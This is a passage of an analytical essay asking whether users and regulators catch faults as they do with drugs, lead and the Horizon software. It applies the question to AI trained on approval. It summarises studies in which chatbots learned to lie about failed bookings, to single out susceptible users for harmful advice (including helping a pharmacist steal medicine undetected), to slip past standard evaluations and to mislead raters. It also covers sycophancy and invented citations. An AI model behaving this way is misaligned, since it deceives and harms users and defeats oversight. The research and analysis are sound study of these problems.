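Better evidence was available in ordinary medical records. In records from several European countries, Patadia and colleagues found a strong association between Vioxx and heart attacks from the third quarter of 2000. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records and compared each patient's use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use months earlier. That method would have revealed the danger two years after the drug's launch, and a more conventional comparison between patients would have taken three. But both teams knew which drug and which illness to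 look for. An analyst in 2000 would have been checking thousands of combinations of drugs and illnesses, many of which would have looked alarming by chance.

Graham said the FDA moved slowly because the office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, and because it treated a drug as safe until someone proved otherwise with 95% certainty. Eight days before the withdrawal, a manager called his study "a scientific rumor". Kweder disputed much of this. She said that colleagues had raised ordinary scientific questions, that smoking and other risk factors make such studies hard to interpret, and that the decisive evidence came from trials in which the FDA had insisted on careful monitoring of heart problems. In both accounts, patients' complaints played almost no part.

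### How many drug reactions go unreported?

Vioxx could be an unlucky exception, so it helps to know how often people report harmful drug reactions in general. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reactions researchers found by searching intensively with the number that reached the official reporting system. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, and the middle half of the rates fell between 82% and 98%.

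Most serious drug reactions also went unreported. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share that went unreported was 85%. In the general-practice studies that separated out the more serious reactions, doctors failed to report 80% of them, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, 95% of the more serious reactions went unreported.

These numbers are old, and patients in many countries can now report reactions online, which may have improved reporting. More recent work hasn't clearly replaced them. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, examined why professionals fail to report, with attention to their knowledge and attitudes. Moslemzadeh and colleagues (2026) put under-reporting of serious reactions above 90%, but they took the figure from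 earlier research.

Regulators can still notice a dangerous drug when 94% of the reactions to it go unreported. If a drug causes 1,000 cases of an otherwise very rare liver disease, doctors might report only 60, but 60 cases among people taking the same drug would alarm any regulator. Sixty heart attacks among elderly people with arthritis would not, because heart attacks are already common in that group. The true share of unreported harm could also be higher than 94%, because the researchers could count only the reactions that they themselves connected to a drug. If a drug made a common illness slightly more common, even an intensive search of individual cases might miss the effect.

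### A poison in the petrol

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol stations began selling leaded fuel in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, some of them hallucinating violently, and dozens more fell ill. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and in 1925 its makers suspended sales.

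A government committee then compared about 250 drivers, mechanics and other workers and found no good grounds for a ban. Its members warned that years of wider use might cause harm too gradual for their short study to detect, and they asked for further research, which the government didn't fund. For the next four decades, much of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist funded by the lead industry, who considered the levels of lead he found in ordinary people natural and harmless.

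People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. The workers' deaths were sudden and strange, and they happened at one plant, so factories soon introduced precautions. Among the public, lead slightly lowered children's intelligence and increased heart disease in adults, but both problems have many other causes. There was also no unexposed group to compare the victims with, because traffic had spread the lead almost everywhere. A doctor who measured the lead in a child's blood would find a level that looked normal only because other children had been breathing the same air.

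The geochemist Clair Patterson broke this circle without studying patients. He had been measuring tiny quantities of lead to date the Earth, and kept finding contamination. In 1965 he argued that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead, and he later found the rise in lead recorded in layers of Greenland ice. American regulators ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973. It helped, by coincidence, that lead ruins the catalytic converters carmakers were about to install to reduce smog. As sales of leaded petrol fell between 1976 and 1980, the average American's blood lead fell by about 37%.

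The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans then living by a total of about 824 million points, or between two and three points each. The estimate depends on an assumed relation between blood lead and IQ, and no test could show how many points a particular person had lost.

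### Accounting software that accused its users

The people harmed by Horizon noticed the harm straight away. Horizon is accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of those branches, and their contracts required them to cover unexplained losses. Bugs in Horizon sometimes made it show more money than the branch held. The Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster and often prosecuted for theft or false accounting.

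One bug was discovered in 2015 after a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000. The screen appeared to freeze, and Horizon entered the transfer four times, creating a false debt of £24,000. Fujitsu investigated and found more than 100 similar incidents going back to 2010.

Sub-postmasters complained from the start. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, disputed his losses from 2000, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble, so each caller had to consider that the fault might be their own. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. The Post Office kept insisting that the system was reliable, and the courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. That evidence was in Fujitsu's records of known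 errors, which the defendants did not have.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on Horizon. Bates and 554 others sued, and in December 2019 a High Court judge who had seen the error records ruled that bugs had created false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's denials to claiming that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the rest in 2024, months after a television drama made the scandal famous. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

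Users can therefore complain early, loudly and correctly without getting a defect fixed. A dishonest or careless shopkeeper might have made the same complaints, and theft and bad bookkeeping are common enough to be plausible explanations. The Post Office also judged the complaints by consulting Horizon, the software they were about. In the example of the failed bookings, an engineer could settle the matter by reading the booking log, but in this case Horizon itself was the log.

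### Which faults people correct quickly

| Product | Time until someone with power accepted the fault | Time from then to an effective correction | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Note 7 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 26 reported burns in the US by mid-September 2016, plus damaged property |
| Vioxx | 1 to 5 years | 4 years to a few days | Estimates of 28,000 to 160,000 excess cases in the US |
| Leaded petrol | About 50 years in the US | 23 more years in the US, 48 worldwide | Slight brain damage across whole populations, and heart disease |
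| Horizon | About 20 years | More than 4 years for most convictions | More than 900 convictions, bankruptcies and suicides |

Correction was fast when the harm was sudden, distinctive, and easy to trace to the product. A burning phone meets all three conditions. Heart attacks are sudden, but they are common and have many possible causes. The harm from lead was neither sudden nor distinctive. A Horizon shortfall appeared at a specific time on a specific screen, but it was easy to mistake for theft, and the organisation that could have traced its cause chose not to.

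In all three slow cases, people established the fault by comparing the product with something independent of it. Merck had a placebo group, Patterson had old ice, and the judge had Fujitsu's error records. More complaints of the same kind would have achieved much less. Drug regulators already had a worldwide system for collecting complaints, and the Post Office had a helpline.

We can't estimate from four famous cases what fraction of defects people catch, because somebody eventually caught the defect in all four, and defects that nobody notices are never counted. For new drugs, Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4% are eventually withdrawn because of serious harm that the original trials missed. That figure is a minimum for how often trials miss such harm, because a harmful drug that nobody suspects stays on sale.

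Raters in effect select the wrong answers whose errors are hardest to see, whereas Samsung did not select its defective batteries for being hard to detect. The faults that remain in AI trained on approval should therefore include fewer that are as obvious as a burning phone and proportionately more that are as hard to attribute to a product as a heart attack. How many more is an empirical question, but the speed of the Note 7 recall probably overstates how quickly such faults would be corrected.

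### Every case ended in correction

A defender of the objection can accept all this and point out that people corrected even the slow cases. Leaded petrol is the hardest case, because it reached almost every country, damaged the brains of the people who would have to discover the problem, and had the backing of a wealthy industry. Those countries still grew richer, their scientists worked out what was happening, and their governments stopped it. None of the four products came close to destroying a society. If correction can be this slow and clumsy without catastrophe, the objection may not depend on quick detection.

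This is a serious reply, and it supports the premise that people can recover from the harm a defect does before it is fixed. But none of these products could have destroyed a society, however long correction took. Vioxx could harm only those who swallowed it. Horizon affected people who ran post offices. Leaded petrol did a small amount of damage to each child, and children born after it was withdrawn escaped most of it. Recovery from these defects is therefore weak evidence that slow correction would be enough for a product that could do far more harm.

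So the damage stayed limited mainly because of the products themselves, and the long delays before correction would matter much more for a product without such limits. This doesn't show that AI is such a product. Someone who fears a catastrophe still has to explain how unplanned errors could cause one, and why the people affected could not recover from it as they did from lead.

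## Are the errors scattered?

According to the locality premise, each error is small, independent of other errors, and contained. An error can have one of these properties without the others. A chatbot that sends every visitor to the same mediocre restaurant makes small errors, but they all have the same cause. If a chatbot persuades one diabetic to stop taking insulin, the error may be a one-off and still kill him. A slightly wrong figure in a company's accounts does little harm at first, but later calculations can carry it into tax returns and loan applications.

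### A thousand advisers

If 1,000 people take the same question to 1,000 different human advisers, each of whom is independently wrong 1% of the time, about ten people will get a wrong answer, and the chance that more than 30 do is below one in ten million. If all 1,000 people instead consult a single AI model that is also wrong 1% of the time but gives everyone the same answer, usually nobody gets a wrong answer, but there is a 1% chance that everyone does. As with the 1,000 companies that all relied on one model, the average is still ten people, but large numbers of people are far more likely to be wrong at once.

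Independent advisers also make errors easier to notice. Anyone who doubts an answer can ask a second adviser, who will be right 99 times out of 100. Someone who asks the same model again gets the same wrong answer and may well take it as confirmation.

Real models aren't quite so uniform, because they choose their words partly at random. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of one small model go wrong together. The copies chose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions, then bet on their choices in a simulated market. The correlation between their errors, which would be 0 for independent advisers and 1 for identical ones, was about 0.70. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among N advisers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

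equivalent independent advisers = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.70, ten copies are equivalent to 1.38 independent advisers, and 1,000 copies are equivalent to 1.43. In the experiment, a market of 40 copies was no more accurate than one copy.

Training on preferences seems to be part of the cause. In Tulu 3, a family of openly published models, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after the developers trained a small version on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In a version about nine times larger, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75. Questions about popular misconceptions probably exaggerate the correlation, since models pick up the same misconceptions from the same text. But the questions can't easily explain the rise, because they were the same before and after the training.

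Consulting models from different companies gives people some protection. When Begin and colleagues compared different models, the correlation fell to 0.40, so ten advisers are as useful as about 2.2 independent ones. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would have got an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% of applicants got none.

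Some of this agreement may be what independent models would also show. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much we would expect from independent models. The 33% figure is calculated as if all wrong answers were equally tempting, but if one is very plausible, people answering independently will tend to choose it too.

One advantage of a shared fault is that somebody is more likely to find it. Suppose one user in 200 can recognise a particular wrong answer. If human advisers mislead ten people, there is a 5% chance that any of them notices. If a model misleads 1,000, the chance is over 99%, and about five people will notice the same mistake by the same company. The company can then correct it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did by withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

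Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a similar point about hiring. They argue that discrimination might be easier to detect and eliminate if every employer used the same algorithm, because each result would follow directly from a single ranking. They accept that several different algorithms can pool more information than one of similar quality, but think critics have exaggerated the dangers of sharing an algorithm.

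This reply works when the fault affects everyone who asks and at least a few of them can recognise it. But approval gaming can also produce faults that most users never encounter.

### A chatbot that treated 2% of users differently

The clearest demonstration comes from Williams and colleagues, whose chatbot learned to lie about failed bookings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta. In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations with simulated users, and a language model playing those users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot on both groups and began again with the new version. There were four settings:

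| Setting | What the user brought | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful habit, and a wish to hear that it was fine | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, which the booking tool failed to process | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks and nudge the user to go ahead |
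| Politics | A political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Some of the resulting advice was appalling. In the therapy setting, the chatbot encouraged a pharmacist with a lottery addiction to sell medicine from her workplace, called this "a temporary loan", and told her how to avoid detection.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is plausible for bookings, since no customer can see the error message, but much less so for therapy, where many people would rather hear the truth. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mixed populations, and the chatbot learned to single out the 2% of users who rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits.

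Standard evaluations detected very little. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy and one of how often a model completes sentences offensively. One of the sycophancy tests checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. Scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users. The scores of the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users matched those of the original model.

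If a chatbot misbehaves in nine out of ten conversations with 2% of its users, it misbehaves in 1.8% of conversations overall. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A standard test is even less likely to catch the problem if none of its questions resemble messages from a susceptible user.

### Remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

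The other remedy was to have a second AI model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried several versions, which often reduced the harm, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage customers, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The vetoing model could see the booking errors, and its instructions explained that hiding them from the user was deception, but it still let the discouragement through.

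This result is worse than it may look, because the filter removed the lie that would eventually have led to a complaint. A customer with a false confirmation will discover the problem at the airport, but one who decides against the trip may never learn that the booking system was broken.

### How far can we trust the experiment?

The chatbot was small even by the standards of 2024. The researchers saw similar behaviour in other models up to about three times its size, but these were still much smaller than today's chatbots. They also chose settings where they expected trouble. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting the harmful choice led to a pleasant experience, which they concede is unrealistic.

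The chatbot also learned to target susceptible users without the background notes, which may have made those users too easy to identify. In these follow-up experiments, half the users were susceptible. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to distinguish them during the conversation and did so imperfectly, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

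Later work suggests that this outcome is common but not inevitable. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 small models in the therapy, advice and politics settings, where half the users were susceptible. In therapy, larger models exploited susceptible users less than smaller ones did, partly because they found harmless replies that users liked just as much. But in advice and politics, larger models exploited them more. Most safety benchmarks failed to predict which models would behave harmfully, although sycophancy scores helped in the advice setting.

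The training method probably matters too. Williams and colleagues picked the highest-rated conversations from a large batch, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, a method that mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say.

Training can also produce small faults that are spread across everyone. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to please simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misbehaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, but it often stayed rare. For example, one model misrepresented the product in 1.4% of its sales pitches, up from 0.9%.

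Companies that train on feedback from real users have met cruder faults. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot to attract heart reactions. It got up to 28% more of them, but pushing too hard produced a model that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!", a fault anyone could see. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a commercial chatbot, reports that models predicting users' thumbs-ups were too easy to game for direct use in training, so the team used them only to help rank candidate answers. This is somewhat reassuring, but ranking answers by predicted approval still selects for it.

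### How many people reward bad answers?

The 2% in the experiment was an assumption, and its relevance depends on whether such people exist. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgments about chatbot answers. People slightly preferred the more agreeable answer, which won more often than it lost by about 11 percentage points in one collection, 9 in another and 1.5 in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreeing with the user was the right thing to do.

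This counts against the idea that people generally reward flattery. But the averages combine very different results. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on a public website for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. People in a dataset designed to represent diverse values across five countries slightly disfavoured the more agreeable answer. The data therefore suggest that bad answers win approval from some people and on some topics, which is closer to the mixed population that Williams and colleagues simulated than to their first runs.

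Chatbots also increasingly have the information to treat people differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that behaviour can vary greatly depending on whether a model has a stored profile of the user. An engineer who tests a chatbot from a new account may therefore see fewer errors than someone who has confided in it for a year.

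### Scattered errors are harder to see

The locality premise is weakest in assuming that errors are independent. Users of one model are exposed to the same faults, and different models have many faults in common. Many errors are small, but the advice to the pharmacist shows that we can't assume they all are. We know least about whether errors stay contained, because these experiments recorded what chatbots wrote and not what happened to anyone afterwards. The faults did spread beyond the settings that produced them. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained only on the advice setting also lied about bookings.

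Errors can still be scattered in the sense that they reach only a few people, who don't know one another. This limits the number of victims, which supports the objection, but it also makes the fault harder to find. The difficulty is greater than with an ordinary product because training on approval steers harmful answers towards the people who approve of them, and they are the least likely to complain.

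Suppose a million people each have one conversation with a chatbot, and it gives 18,000 of them a harmful answer. If the errors fall on users at random and one victim in 100 reports the problem, the developer gets 180 reports. If they fall on people who are happy with the answer, and only one in 10,000 reports it, the developer gets about two. Those two reports look like isolated oddities, even though all 18,000 harmful answers came from the same fault in the same model.

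Someone who looks for these errors can do better than this. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied assistants that a business had secretly instructed to promote a particular option. Approval gaming involves no such instructions, but exploitation of vulnerable customers should be about as hard to spot in either case. AI judges without special training were right at most 62% of the time on average when distinguishing exploitative sales pressure from the ordinary kind, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79% to 83%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training.

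The researchers had more success comparing conversations in pairs. They sent each assistant two messages that were identical except that one customer said money was extremely tight and the other said it was not an issue. Across nine openly available models, the assistants used the customer's finances to push the promoted option about 10 percentage points more often when money was tight. Two recent GPT models showed no significant tendency to target vulnerable customers, so developers can apparently prevent this behaviour.

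A developer could test for approval gaming in the same way, provided someone guesses which customers to compare. Comparing customers who have money worries with those who don't is an obvious choice, but nobody would think to compare people who like red with people who like blue.

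## Do users notice the errors and complain?

If users noticed the errors and reported them, developers would not have to guess which tests to run. People do notice one kind of AI error often enough that somebody keeps count. Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have been filing court documents that cite cases an AI model made up. If visible errors get corrected anywhere, these should be. A citation gives the case's name and where the decision was published, so anyone with access to the records can check within minutes whether the case exists. The other side has a strong reason to check, and the judge can punish whoever signed the document.

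### Invented cases in court

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge named on a fake opinion.

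*AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database by the French researcher Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on content invented by AI. Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He doesn't try to count the fakes that no court discussed.

Most offenders receive light penalties. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the database in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving a lawyer, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. Among the lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Another 885 American entries involved people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose.

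The number of cases kept rising for three years despite the fines and publicity. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, gives 11 American cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. But Robert reports that the worldwide count has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November.

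The latest figures are too low, because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases in the database date from after September, so at least 33 of the additions were older. Late additions could reduce the fall, but I would guess that it is real, because lawyers were using AI more than ever. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

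It is less clear that catching people caused the fall. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Langham's figures give that some support, because courts imposed monetary sanctions in about 19% of the American cases of 2025 but only 9% of those in early 2026. Courts may still impose some penalties, but fear of punishment looks like a weak explanation for a decline that began as punishment became rarer.

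Better models may not fully explain the fall either. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement didn't continue, and GPT-5.1 had an error rate of 6.57%. At that rate, if errors are independent, a draft with ten citations has about an even chance of including at least one fake. The test covered only free versions, ending with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, so newer models or paid tools could still explain the fall.

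Ordinary correction partly succeeded here. Opponents and judges can expose a fake case soon after somebody files it, but nearly three years passed between the *Mata* judgment and the first sign of a decline. Catching an error in one document did not change the model that produced the error.

The court record is also weaker evidence about users than it seems. The users in these cases, the people who asked the AI for help, either missed the error or filed it anyway. Opponents and judges noticed the errors, but they had little to tell the developer, because the database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in about four fifths of the cases involving American lawyers.

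Approval gaming only partly explains invented citations, because a model that has only learned to predict text will also produce plausible case names. Training on approval can preserve this behaviour, since a rater who doesn't look up the cases will tend to prefer the draft with the impressive citations. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), the computer scientist Dan Klein calls these systems "plausibility engines" and points out that their makers optimise for things like user satisfaction and helpfulness, which are not the same as truth.

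### The same error without an opponent

Scientists cite invented papers much as lawyers cite invented cases, and both are about equally easy to check. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that AI had put 146,932 non-existent references into papers from 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

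The main difference is probably that a scientific paper has no opponent trying to discredit it. A reviewer is usually unpaid and gains little from looking up every reference, while a lawyer who finds a fake case has a good chance of discrediting the other side. So even an error that is very easy to check can go unnoticed if nobody has a reason to check it.

Even in court, opponents catch some errors far more easily than others. Hicks sorts AI's legal mistakes by what it takes to find them. A free search tool can show that a cited case doesn't exist. Someone has to read the decision to discover that a real case doesn't support the point, and checking whether a later court has overturned it takes a specialist service, usually a paid one. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice if the AI conceded a point it should have fought or dropped a good argument. The opponent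 might notice too, but has no reason to complain.

AI can help with some of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old legal briefs and asked GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, to find them. It caught every non-existent case and 84% of the misdescribed real cases. It caught only 18% of wrong page references, mostly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. If lawyers adopt such tools widely, fake cases may almost disappear from filings, and the remaining errors will mostly be ones that take a careful reader to find.

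In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute, a lawyer corrected the visible part of an error and left the rest. The defendants complained that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented points of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer admitted using AI and filed a corrected brief the next day. The new brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The defendants caught those too, because they had already read the decisions.

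### Raters with three minutes

Developers pay raters to look for errors, so we might expect raters to catch more of them than a busy lawyer would. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's errors harder for people to catch, using two tasks for which they already knew the right answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, as evaluators. Each evaluator saw the question, the passage, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the average passage. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

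In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could run it and write their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version each answer came from.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, with different reward models. One imitated people's judgments on this task, and the other imitated the general preferences of visitors to a website for comparing chatbots. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people usually ran two or three very simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

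| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training than before. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the evaluators weren't facing harder questions the second time. On these questions, they were about 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer about a passage when it came from the trained model, and 18 points more likely to accept a faulty program.

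The evaluators' comments help explain the change. In the reading task, the trained models invented evidence or picked it selectively, and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programs became less readable and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. This closely resembles the sorting of the 1,000 answers, where the remaining errors are the ones the raters can't see.

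### Two faults in the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment and ended up disputing it. They were not hostile to the idea, and Carroll had helped run the experiment in which a chatbot lied about failed bookings. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) describes what they found in the original code for the reading task.

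First, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore score whether an argument sounded convincing but could not check it against the story. The human evaluators in the later study did have the passage.

The second fault was that the model answering the questions was given only the start of each story. The code cut each passage after about 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that around 86 to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough to settle the question. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Training couldn't teach the model to answer correctly, so it could improve only the model's arguments.

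They then gave the full story to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason in writing before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

These changes happened together, so the researchers ran another version in which they cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text clearly mattered a lot. But the "reward hacking" they had reproduced earlier did not return, which means the newer model or the written reasoning had been enough to remove it. They used "reward hacking" to mean a rising score with falling accuracy. A model whose score rises while its accuracy stays the same would not count, although it would fit this report's definition of gaming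 approval.

The original experiment's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't had the full story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in finding the truth, and that the original paper doesn't mention the choice. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun that task.

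Their own evidence is also limited, because they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Nobody knows whether the repaired model would have misled people. They accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial products trained on feedback from users, but they question how much of it happens in ordinary training on the judgments of paid raters.

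I think the re-examination is right on that point. The 24-point rise fairly measures how badly people judged those particular models, but it is a poor guide to how much normal RLHF would reduce raters' ability to catch errors. If a developer supplied the text, being right would be an easier way for the model to earn approval.

The faulty set-up still resembles some real conversations. When a person asks a chatbot whether her husband is hiding something, she and the chatbot have only her side of the story. Neither can look up the truth, and she is the one who rates the chatbot's answer.

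### What Claude's users approved of

Conversations of this kind are common enough to study directly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, the company that makes it. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could work against the user:

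- It could lead the user to false beliefs, which they call reality distortion.
- The user could hand over moral judgments to the chatbot, for instance by asking it whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user could hand over personal decisions or actions, for instance by sending messages that the chatbot wrote word for word.

An AI model graded each conversation for its *potential* to do these things, from none to severe. Confirming a delusion about a government plot, for example, would count as severe potential for reality distortion. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) reached that level, and severe ratings for the other two kinds were rarer. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

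The AI's grades are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but that is fairly easy to achieve on a four-level scale. The chatbot rarely made up facts in these conversations. It much more often agreed too readily with what the user already believed, most frequently about what another person was thinking or feeling.

To find out whether users minded, the researchers examined a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share should have been lower if users had recognised these conversations as harmful and resented it.

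Ratings fell once the potential harm had become real, but only for some kinds of harm. The share of thumbs-ups fell well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's instructions in ways that seemed to go against their own values, or had adopted moral judgments that weren't really theirs. Some of these users immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message the chatbot had drafted, and a typical complaint was "it wasn't me".

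The share of thumbs-ups stayed above average where users had come to believe something false. This category combines people who acted on the belief with people who only held it, so the ratings don't show how those who acted rated their conversations. In the December conversations, users who acted on false beliefs had ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators and prepared public announcements, and most still held the beliefs afterward.

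The contrast is partly built into the method. Researchers who read only a transcript often recognise a harmful action because the user comes back and expresses regret, and such a user is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Someone who regretted a message but never reopened the chat would not be counted among the harmed. The low ratings therefore show that people complain when they realise they have made a mistake and return to say so, but not how many people do this.

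The ratings have other limits. A rating applies to a whole conversation, and a user may have liked the other 40 replies. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's own reward models favoured the same kind of answers as users did. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to overstep, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the best one. The selected answers were neither much worse nor much better than the average answer. Developers can therefore avoid passing on the full bias in users' ratings, but this reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did little to reduce the problem.

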